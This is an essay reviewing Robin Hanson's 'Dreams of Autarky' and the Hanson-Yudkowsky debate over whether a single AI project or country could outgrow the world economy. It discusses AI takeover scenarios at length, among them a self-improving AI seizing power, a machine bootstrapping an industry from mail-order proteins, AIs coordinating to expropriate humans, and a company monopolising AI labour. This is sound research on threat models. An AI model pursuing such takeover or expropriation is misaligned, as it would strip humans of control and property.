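# Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky": can one AI project outgrow the world economy?

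## Hanson's case: growth depends on everyone else

In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) argued that people who forecast dramatic technological change tend to make the same mistake of imagining machines, colonies and research groups that need very little from the rest of the world. Economists call self-sufficiency without trade autarky. Its opposite is the division of labor, in which people, firms and regions specialize in some tasks and exchange the results. Hanson credited the worldwide division of labor with making humanity rich, and he doubted that anyone would soon give it up. One forecast he questioned was that a small group would build an AI that keeps improving itself until the group can take over the world.

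The essay entered the debate about AI in November 2008, when Hanson posted excerpts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and had earlier worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 the two argued on the blog over whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly and what would follow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is the debate's nickname for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability.

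### How fast, and how local

Hanson took the prospect of very fast growth seriously but doubted that it would happen in one place. In *Wrapping Up*, his post of 7 December 2008, he wrote that history gives reason to watch for a shift, some time in the next century, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. He called locality "the real sticking point". In a local takeoff, very fast growth is concentrated in one project, which pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a distributed takeoff, many projects and trading partners share the growth and none of them dominates.

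In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. The two debated concentration again in person in June 2011. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* gives the question as whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

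Hanson's own picture of a fast, distributed takeoff involves "ems", his word for whole-brain emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. In *Emulations Go Foom* he supposed that once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The winner would be perhaps a year ahead of its rivals. It would then need a long time to cut costs, during which competitors could catch up or overtake it. Emulated workers would speed up the whole economy and make their owners extremely rich, but nobody would rule the world. This scenario depends heavily on Hanson's guess that there are few workable approaches to emulation, so that a laggard can copy the leader without starting again.

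### Three versions of one text

Hanson posted his first *Dreams of Autarky* to a mailing list of futurists on 9 September 1999. It gave a paragraph each to self-copying factories, space colonies, human-level AI and local takeoff, which he called a "local singularity". David Blenkinsop, a list member, asked how a technological takeover differed from an ordinary coup. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, replied that people have feared coups since ancient times and stay alert to them, whereas in the new scenario a sudden technical advance gives a small group enormous power while few are watching or able to stop it. He found the scenario hard to take seriously and wanted to understand why others on the list had such different intuitions.

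Yudkowsky (1999), one of the others, wrote in the same thread that the smallest group capable of a sudden takeover would be a small country or a very large laboratory. He did not expect a small laboratory to manage it unless AI had by then advanced to "semiautomated design", an exception close to the case he and Hanson argued over nine years later. Hanson (1999) answered "Fair enough" the same morning and revised the text. In the full essay, which he last changed in September 2001, the group that takes over is "a small country or large corporation".

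Hanson's blog post of 27 November 2008 consists of excerpts from the essay and leaves out some of its most useful passages: the history of economic growth, the concession that autarky is physically possible, and the warning that futurists share everyone else's biases. These omissions make the post's argument blunter than the essay's.

### From the tribe to the world economy

Hanson starts with biology. A living cell makes most of what it needs internally, and a body needs little from outside except air, water, food and some warmth. Early humans divided labor only within groups of a few tens of people, and most of humanity lived in small, nearly self-sufficient tribes until a few centuries ago. Then towns filled with specialists, the towns themselves specialized, and trade spread across regions and finally the world. Makers now assemble goods from parts made far away, using materials from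 even farther away. Hanson argues that the gains from this arrangement far exceed the seemingly excessive transport costs, because specialists who work close together are far better at improving their specialty.

Human minds evolved before any of this happened. Hanson infers that people have not come to terms with how much they depend on strangers, and he cites their readiness to restrict foreign trade as a sign of this. He suggests that futurists make the same error and, "perhaps unconsciously", picture the economic unit of the future as something like the ancestral tribe.

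Space colonies are Hanson's plainest example. Lifting material into orbit costs vastly more than moving it around on Earth, so a colony could trade information freely but import only a tiny share of its physical inputs. Hanson notes that colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants to build them. Enthusiasts liked to compare space colonies with the European settlement of the Americas, but those settlers came from largely self-sufficient farming communities and their techniques worked in the new climate. Even then, substantial settlement waited until the crossing cost about as much as a move within Europe.

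Hanson goes further into the economics of the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds products, including copies of itself, atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler first described tiny self-reproducing plants that could live off the landscape, and later favored refrigerator-sized factories supplied with a few standard chemicals. Hanson put manufacturing as a whole at about 15% of GDP and the physical capital used in manufacturing at about 5%. Atomic control of matter could directly cheapen only the 5%. To cheapen nearly all the rest, one device would have to automate the entire process, including quality control, waste management and error recovery, which would require AI far beyond anything available in 2001. A forecast that nanofactories will cut costs this broadly is therefore also a prediction about AI.

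For AI, Hanson compared software modules and human workers as ways of holding knowledge. Small software modules are cheap to run and copy, but they depend on their context and are expensive to adapt when it changes. Human workers are expensive but adapt well, because each has a broad stock of common sense. Firms therefore gave machines the heavy computation and people the jobs requiring general knowledge. An AI that could pass the Turing test, by convincing someone in conversation that it is human, would combine a worker's broad knowledge with the low cost of software in a single module. Hanson thought copying human brains might achieve this but considered other routes unpromising. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build such a module.

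### What a local singularity requires

In the full essay, the passage on the local singularity opens by conceding that growth could become much faster. The world economy had been doubling about every 15 years, compared with about every 1,000 years before the industrial revolution and about every 200,000 before farming. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of 200 with farming and nearly 70 with industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between four and twelve weeks. Hanson wrote that it is "not crazy" to imagine such a jump, and he has kept to that view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects an economy that may double every few months or faster.

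Hanson objects that the world economy "grows together", with advances in each place depending on advances everywhere else. Designing smaller chips gets harder every year, but progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. In earlier times, when distance cut regions off from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Hanson describes a takeover scenario in which a group makes a sudden advance in some field, and the advance helps it make further advances in that field. The cycle repeats, quickly and at first quietly, until nobody can stop the group. Hanson finds that this scenario rests on two assumptions. The first is that progress in the field depends only on advances within that field, which a small group can keep producing at will. The second is that great progress in that field alone is enough to take over the world.

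Simple arithmetic shows how much the assumption of self-contained progress matters. Suppose a project's own tools do half the work behind each advance, while the rest of the world does the other half at a fixed pace. Making the tools ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of about 1.8, and even infinitely fast tools would only double its speed. Runaway growth requires the outside share to be tiny, or the project to find a way of doing that work itself. The other assumption can fail separately, since a company could own brilliant and very valuable chip designs but have no influence over factories, energy or armies.

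Hanson wrote, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description." That is hard to dispute as a claim about the past, but it is weaker as a forecast, because the people he was answering agreed that the technology would be new.

### UberTool

Two weeks before he posted the excerpts, Hanson raised the same doubt as an investment problem in *Fund UberTool?* (12 November 2008). He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. These relations can form loops, and when a loop is short and the aid is strong, its tools may improve very quickly for a while, though such bursts usually run out. Hanson counted at most three bursts in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world growth rates.

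UberTool is an imaginary company that claims to have found a loop of this kind. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of using its tools to improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so he asked what would convince them that UberTool had even that chance.

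Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood in detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. But if a head start on a self-improving technology confers great power, his team had about as good a head start as any team could have.

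Hanson (2008) reported in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone who did not believe the story about UberTool should believe the one about a small team of AI minds.

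Engelbart's case clearly shows that having the right ideas early is not enough. It is weak evidence about secrecy, because he demonstrated his inventions in public. It is also weak evidence about machines that do the improving themselves, because the pace of his work depended throughout on human engineers, whom the tools helped only a little. Yudkowsky focused on this last difference and argued that Engelbart failed because the loop between better tools and faster engineering was too weak.

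### What lets a leader pull away

In *Friendliness Factors*, on 16 November, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the winner of a race finishes ahead of the others. Several bear directly on locality. Interdependence narrows the gap because when firms need inputs from one another, the winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains. Leaks narrow it too, since rivals copy whatever they can learn about the leader's methods, and shared standards help them use what they learn. Cumulative advantage, where earlier wins make the next one easier, widens the gap. So does what he called lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices and a competitor who gets them right can leap ahead.

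Hanson used the list to interpret history. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, the most unequal outcome possible. The gains from farming and industry spread far more widely, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking much more easily by then. By this reasoning, information should leak even more easily in the next transition.

After Hanson cleared up a misunderstanding over the word "friendliness", Yudkowsky accepted every factor then on the list. He added several more, including how quickly a competitor's output turns back into one of its inputs, and said he gave the most weight to that and to cumulative advantage. The two men shared a rough model of what makes a takeoff local, but disagreed about which factors would be large when the competitors were AIs.

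### The bias and the economics

Hanson makes separate psychological and economic claims. The psychological claim is that futurists imagine autarky because their minds evolved in tribes. Even if true, this does not refute any scenario, since people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons. Hanson partly admits this in the full essay, where he observes that futurists like to blame their critics' doubts on wishful thinking, and that critics can say the same about a belief in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. A diagnosis of bias can at most lower one's trust in a hunch that nobody has backed with an argument.

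Hanson's evidence for the bias is also thin. He points to similarities among several forecasts and to the popularity of trade barriers. But his own account of space colonies suggests that enthusiasts assumed self-sufficiency because freight to orbit is so expensive, which would explain at least that forecast without appealing to ancestral tribes.

Only Hanson's economic claim can count against a local takeoff. If AI research draws on chips, electricity, ideas and money that thousands of other organizations supply, a lone project will struggle to grow much faster than its suppliers. The strength of this argument depends on what share of its inputs the project gets from outside and how much of that share an AI could replace, neither of which Hanson estimated.

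Hanson wrote that high levels of autarky are "not physically impossible", so the question is whether people will think the benefits worth the costs. Almost no one will, because small connected groups are becoming more capable along with small isolated ones, and remain far ahead of them. That is a sound reason to expect that factories, colonies and software will "typically" stay dependent on the rest of the world. But a takeover needs only one exception, and a group that expected to end up in charge of everything might accept losses that no ordinary business would.

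A project can also depend on other people's products without sharing its own. UberTool could buy its computers and electricity on the open market and still keep its discoveries secret. An argument about trade in goods does not rule this out unless knowledge also depends on exchange. Chris Hibbert (2000), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, wrote to Hanson that people are interdependent "for inventions and discovery" as well as for their economy, and that the essay had underplayed this. Hanson (2000) replied in the same thread that he had given it less emphasis because the case there "isn't quite as strong", though still "reasonably strong". A self-improving AI would begin with invention, so Hanson's argument is weakest at the start of the process he most wanted to rule out.

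## Yudkowsky's case: a system that makes its own inputs

Of Yudkowsky's essays, *Total Nano Domination* reads most like a reply to Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky", but it came first. Both are dated 27 November 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book prints Yudkowsky's essay directly before Hanson's. Yudkowsky answered Hanson directly in the comments under "Dreams of Autarky", and most fully on 3 December in *Permitted Possibilities, and Locality*.

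### Why Engelbart needed Intel

Yudkowsky began with a fact that favors Hanson. For decades people had used computers to build better computers, yet no group or country had turned a lead in computing into a lasting advantage over everyone else. He explained that these projects still depended on others for their inputs. Engelbart, for example, needed Intel for chips and the power company for electricity, because making equally good chips and equally cheap power himself would have been very expensive.

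This dependence tied Engelbart's fortunes to those of his suppliers and also limited how far he could build on his own gains. A company that keeps its discoveries secret cannot use them to improve chips that others design or to cut the cost of electricity that others generate, so its gains compound only through the work it does in-house.

Hanson could have accepted all of this. Both men thought that depending on outside suppliers holds a lone project back, and Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if a technology removed the need for them. His example was the nanofactory, a machine that builds with atoms, which are available almost anywhere. If it can make solar cells, it can also power itself. Its owner might not need the outside economy for either energy or materials.

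Yudkowsky did not think a project could take off just by making its own inputs. He doubted that Engelbart could have taken off even with his own chip plant and power station, because his tools sped up his engineers too little. Yudkowsky borrowed a measure from nuclear physics, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Likewise, owning the factory does not help a project if each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement.

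### Races between self-supplying systems

Yudkowsky called a system "self-swallowing" when it takes over the production of its own inputs, and he argued that races between such systems are less stable. If someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could probably not have used it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories. The owner of a nanofactory with a library of designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria might succeed, because the nanofactory could build whatever it needed, including copies of itself.

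Small leads also matter more when nobody has to build a new plant to exploit them. News of a 50% better battery often comes to nothing because the battery is too expensive or too hard to manufacture. If nanofactories could rebuild everything at once, a defense chief might have five minutes before a rival's weapons contained the new battery. With ems, a lead also speeds up research. At ten thousand times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year of thinking. A state that made its ems 50% faster fifty minutes before anyone else would gain an extra half-year of research, which it could use to look for the next speedup.

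Yudkowsky made large concessions, however. Self-replication comes in degrees, and a machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, none would suddenly become the sole owner of a self-copying factory. By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from the raw materials around them, many others would have machines that did so from prepared feedstock, and the old nuclear missiles would still deter an attack. A self-copying machine is also not itself a weapon, and a week's lead might be too short to design one.

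Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without a single winner, mainly because design is difficult. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them, in an international supply chain, to make the bits do what people want. Free manufacturing would not remove that work. This concession shifts the argument from factories to researchers. A project that could build anything would still need the rest of the world's ideas until it had enough designers of its own, which in Yudkowsky's scenario would be ems or AIs.

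Hanson welcomed the post as finally reaching the heart of Yudkowsky's argument. He asked whether the scenario assumed local production so efficient that one team could make more ems in a day than all the other teams combined. Yudkowsky replied that he was not focusing on material production, since a cubic meter of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough. He also accepted that a slow approach to emulation, on computers too weak to run ems quickly, would give the first team no special advantage. On this account, the winner needs a stock of powerful computers and a sudden improvement in how to use them. Others may have built the computers, so the winner need not be self-sufficient at the start.

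### Automation and local production

In the comments under "Dreams of Autarky", Yudkowsky defended the idea of a closed factory. He argued that automating one step brings little benefit while people still control the others, because the line cannot run at full speed until every step is automated. Operations that happen a trillion times have to be automatic, as they are inside a computer chip. Nanotechnology would make automation easier, since engineers would design every part at a scale where physical interactions are regular, and no people would be moving around the factory floor. He expected the change to be gradual, as in DNA sequencing, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems needed no operator.

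Hanson agreed about the trend but denied that it led to autarky. "A high degree of automation need not induce a high degree of local production," he wrote. Each group could automate a different part of the process and ship physical inputs to the others.

Yudkowsky answered with a comparison from computing. Special-purpose hardware performs many tasks much faster, and sending information costs almost nothing, yet the typical computer did its own work on general-purpose processors instead of sending it to distant specialized hardware. He granted that this "proves nothing". Hanson replied that manufacturing and computing were both old enough to have adapted to their circumstances, and that nobody knew in which direction future circumstances would change them.

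Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange. A fully automated factory can still buy its parts from another fully automated factory. The comparison with processors concerns how people use computers and is weak evidence about how they make them, since many specialized firms help make a general-purpose chip. The comparison is also weaker now, because people routinely send their hardest computing tasks to remote data centers full of chips designed for AI.

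Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, raised a better objection in the same thread when he asked whether a Manhattan Project backed by a major power would count as a small group. Hanson said that it was probably the largest isolated research project in history relative to world output, but still took only a small fraction of that output. Shulman answered that it had employed a large portion of the world's best scientists in the relevant fields. A project can therefore use a tiny share of world output and still employ most of the people whose work it depends on.

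### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

Hanson's *Total Tech Wars*, posted on 29 November, turned from production to motives. It argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war, and that a group expecting total war will refuse to trade and so bring the war about. Hanson granted that a group making the last breakthrough in emulation, when the computers cost far less than human wages, could become enormously rich. But he thought it would be far better for such firms to seek profits and let themselves become interdependent, expecting others to do the same. He said that anyone who expected this technology, unlike earlier ones, to produce a winner-take-all contest needed to explain why.

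Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the outcome depends on the technology more than on anyone's attitude. He described three possible landscapes:

| Landscape | If projects keep their advances private | If projects share their advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No project dominates | No project dominates |
| Steep | One project pulls ahead as its gains compound | The leader controls only a small part of progress and cannot dominate |
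| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One project can take over | One further discovery can still let a project take over |

Expectations can be self-fulfilling only on steep ground, where the result depends on whether people choose to share. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep ground and AI a cliff. On a cliff, a project could trade fairly for years and then find something that made further trade pointless. It could also stop sharing its own results early and continue to read everyone else's.

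Hanson was not satisfied with the classification. To claim that AI would be far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, he wrote, "you need a damn good additional argument." He allowed that Yudkowsky might be able to make one from the shape of the landscape, but said he had not yet seen it. The next day, in *Stuck In Throat*, he wrote that he found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, far faster than rival teams could catch up or react.

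On 2 December, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting sudden jumps in AI ability. Brains in the human lineage grew fivefold over about five million years, but a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected another jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, because it could then redesign the whole process that had produced it.

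These mechanisms are possible, but no measurements support them, and Hanson was still not persuaded. On 10 December, in *What Core Argument?*, he estimated that the scenario required more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the scenario involved some years of ordinary development to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and more after that. This version is easier to believe, but it also gives rivals more time to notice.

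### Why AIs might not trade what they learn

*Permitted Possibilities, and Locality* addresses the other feature of the cliff landscape, the difficulty of sharing. Yudkowsky first describes the path for AI that he thinks Hanson considers most likely, warning that he may have got it wrong. In this scenario, many AIs would each match or exceed humans in their own specialty, trade knowledge and skills, and together speed up the world economy.

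Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. He argued that a human ability is the product of a kind of economy inside the brain, where specialized parts pass information to one another. His analogy keeps the division of labor but places it inside a single machine. An AI that could do biological research as humans do it, but nothing else, would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Chess programs do have a narrow skill, but they achieve it by inhuman methods. He thought that work requiring new hypotheses and long-range strategy would need a mind able to learn many different jobs.

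Yudkowsky also argued that AIs with different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned. AI researchers in 2008 could download data, such as collections of chess games, but they could not buy ready-made understanding to plug into a new program. Even two AIs running identical code would form separate concepts on seeing their first apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Sharing would be harder still between different designs, and cheaper computing would make learning from raw data ever easier. Improvements to an AI's code would stay with that AI for the same reason. A general algorithm might be worth selling, but only AIs that already understood AI theory could install it, and he expected the takeoff to have started by the time such AIs existed.

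Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, including AIs built on a common design so that they could share. His argument depends on the diversity of AI systems in 2008, and he said the conclusion would change if that changed drastically.

It also proves less than he needed. People cannot copy skills from one brain to another, but they have traded the products of those skills for millennia. AIs with incompatible minds could do the same, selling one another chip designs or medical discoveries. The barrier would block only trade in improvements to the minds themselves. That matters for a local takeoff only if its speed depends more on those improvements than on chips, power or experimental results.

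### If AIs trade only with one another

Yudkowsky then supposed that he was wrong, and that AIs shared improvements so freely that most of each one's progress came from outside. He wrote that humans would still not be safe, because engineers could apply few of these improvements to emulated brains, which nobody designed for upgrading, and essentially none to biological ones. Humanity would be like a country that can neither receive investment nor adopt new technology.

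Economists usually reply that, by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so there should always be something worth hiring humans to do. Yudkowsky answered that training, supervising and checking an unreliable worker can take more resources than the work is worth. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to get a poor answer. This fallback argument does not support a local takeoff, but if it is right, humans could lose everything even if Hanson is correct about locality.

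Hanson's answer concerned property and law more than wages. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, posted on 9 December, he wrote that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a world of them would spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, posted the same day, he predicted that future beings would enforce limited property rights, such as in land or sunlight, "just to keep peace" among themselves. Even unproductive humans, he thought, would then receive a tiny fraction of an immense income, which would be plenty to live on. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recalled his 2010 comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which he advised that humans and robots keep the peace with each other through the same or similar institutions as each group uses internally.

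Yudkowsky replied that AIs "would have no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out". Hanson had said that nobody would enforce a system granting most future income to a few ancients. Yudkowsky saw a tension in this and asked him to describe how a poor majority of AIs would replace that system. If they could cut the ancients' share from most of the world's income to a sliver, Hanson needed to explain why they would stop there. He said he would consider writing a post about it.

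The same argument continues in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It points out that two AIs can respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Humans did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, of people from other cultures. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, replies that AIs included in existing property law would hesitate to expropriate humans for fear that they would be expropriated next. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he accepts a scenario in which AIs do almost all the work and humans live on income from land and companies.

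Assadi's argument works only if AIs cannot trust that a rule denying property rights to humans would stay limited to humans. The colonial cases count against him, since European states took land abroad while protecting landowners at home. His argument may be strongest if the AIs differ from one another, because an older AI that expected newer ones to overtake it would have its own reason to defend owners who no longer produce much.

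### Why the leading country does not run away

Yudkowsky returned to locality in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that forms the last chapter of the debate book. He began by asking why the country that knows the most does not pull further and further ahead, as it should if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to produce.

He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. But human ancestors pulled steadily ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. If genes had spread between the species as inventions spread between countries, chimpanzees would have kept up.

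This is close to Hanson's explanation of why farming and industry produced less inequality than earlier transitions, and it breaks the disagreement down into a list of conditions. In Yudkowsky's extreme local case, there are few leading projects, they publish little, their designs are incompatible, and one of them finds an unshared algorithm that pushes k past 1. A late burst of ability then turns a seven-day lead into a huge technological gap. In his extreme global case, there are many similar AIs, and selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky noted that reality could mix the two.

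He also treated speed as a separate factor. His example, which he called too extreme even for him to believe, was a trick that led to superintelligence within five seconds. A rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, even if the field shared its work openly. Sharing helps followers keep up only if it happens faster than the leader improves.

Yudkowsky also argued that a raw count of the outside world's computing power greatly overstates the competition. Counting every synapse in seven billion people gives roughly 10^26 operations per second, which no project could hope to match. But most people are not scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and they exchange ideas through the narrow channel of speech. After such discounts, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilization effectively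 applies to improving AI.

That is his most direct answer to Hanson's point about the division of labor, though he offered it as a suspicion and didn't work out the total. It also covers only thinking, so a project that out-thought every AI researcher in the world would still run on chips from other people's factories.

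## Could one project supply its own production?

In *Whither Manufacturing?* (2 December 2008), posted five days after "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that people had drawn too broad a lesson from the personal computer. Many forecasters in the 1970s expected everyone to share a few huge machines, because big machines calculated more cheaply. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and buyers rushed to get personal computers even though each calculation cost more. Nanotechnology enthusiasts then pictured manufacturing moving into the home too. Hanson replied that "there is no general law of increasingly local production", and noted that computing was already becoming less local again.

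### What makes production local

Producers weigh the savings of a large plant against its drawbacks. Hanson's rough rule for bulk materials is that a plant's output rises with its volume while the cost of its machinery rises with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. But large plants have to ship their products farther, and small local ones can offer more variety, try more methods and deliver sooner. Where patents and similar protections are weak, producers often prefer to sell parts and keep their methods secret. Many do not fully know how they achieve their quality. A project that wanted to replace its suppliers could therefore buy their parts for years without learning how to make them.

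In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson described what it would take for production to become local. General-purpose plants would have to be so cheap to build and reprogram that they beat specialized plants, even though specialized plants use less time, energy and material. They would also have to run almost without people, even when something broke. In his most radical scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year, and he conceded that the first company or military power to manage this could gain a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". The size of the advantage would depend on what production cost just before, and its suddenness on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of designs ready to use.

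Hanson points out that manufacturing capital is only a small part of the economy. This is a fair warning about relying on factories alone, but it would not limit a company whose AIs could also do people's work. Hanson estimated on a mailing list in July 2000 that about 70% of US income went to human labor and skill.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could start with very little equipment. In the comments under *Whither Manufacturing?* he asked why it would need more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson answered that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. William Newman, another commenter, accepted that a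 brilliant enough protein designer might need to order only one protein. But he doubted that such a designer would belong to an obscure group, because large organizations would pay billions of dollars for that kind of computing long before a small one could afford it.

In a later post, *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson asked why nobody fears that one city will absorb the world economy. He cited estimates that land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The fivefold jump suggests that the estimates are unreliable, but the land is clearly worth a great deal, mainly because people want to be near the others they expect to find there. Anyone who could create the same expectation on another fifty-mile square could sell the land for trillions. Hanson argued that nobody does this because a city depends on many details being right, and no one understands them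 all. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason, since their parts depend on one another as a city's residents do.

The analogy holds better for design than for speed. A planner cannot copy New York a thousand times, change one street in each copy and keep the best result. A developer can do nearly that with software, but it is much harder to do with factories.

### When size feeds on itself

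A group willing to accept losses to gain dominance may not behave like the ordinary producers Hanson described. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores when such a bid for dominance could succeed. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and describes his conclusions as tentative.

Davidson starts from AGI, by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. An economy with AGI can invest its output in more labor, which produces more output, which pays for more labor. He expects this loop to make growth superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His illustration uses the equation

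Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. In this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster simply because it is bigger.

Suppose k is 1 and the world consists of two blocs with starting outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 that don't trade with or copy each other.

| Time | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
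|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger one's share would stay at 60%. Under the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite shortly after time 1.6. No economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can describe growth only for a limited period.

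Davidson also explains the effect as a fixed lead in time. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both later double their output every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

Trade changes the calculation because, as Hanson said, countries that rely on one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves without it, they would form a bloc three times the size of the US economy. Under the equation above, the US share would then fall from 25% to less than 5% by time 1.2. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

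Davidson thinks a lead in AI might get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%, or China about two thirds. The United States and its main allies together already produce just over half. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because it led the industrial revolution and still finished with only 8%.

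### The cost of going it alone

Davidson then takes up the objection closest to Hanson's, that no country is self-sufficient. His equation treats output as a single quantity, but growth needs many different products, and no country makes all of them. The essential steps in making chips, for example, are spread across the world. If the United States stopped trading, it could not make more advanced chips until it rediscovered the knowledge held by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines that print them.

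Davidson accepts that a sudden break would greatly reduce output, but he does not think this would keep other countries from being outgrown. Suppose the United States already produces more than half of world output and the break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half and would still be on course to outgrow the others. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that avoids the loss for everyone and still lets it outgrow them. Or it could withdraw gradually, so that its output never falls and only grows more slowly for a time. He finds this especially plausible. If output were doubling every year, or even every week, a short slowdown would matter little compared with lasting dominance.

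This answer relies heavily on the losses being equal. If a break cuts the output of a country with 60% of world output to a third, but cuts the others' output only to two-thirds, the country's share drops to about 43%, and under the equation its rivals now have the advantage. The size of each side's loss depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace. A country that leads in AI but imports its chip-making machines might lose more than the countries that sell them. Gradual withdrawal reduces this danger, but it also gives the suppliers time to find other customers and build what they lack.

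Davidson considers another way such a plan could fail. If 51 of 100 equal owners can break away and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to break away in the first place. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. He is more worried that followers would copy the leader's technology.

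Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because growth must slow when technology nears its limits, and the others would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. That would require the kind of settlement that Hanson thought hardest to supply from home, though Hanson was writing about colonies of people and Davidson means self-copying machines.

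### One company against the rest

In the essay's appendix, which comes closest to the original debate, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would eventually control nearly all the world's mental labor, because AI would by then do far more of it than humans. It would still need factories, machines and robots.

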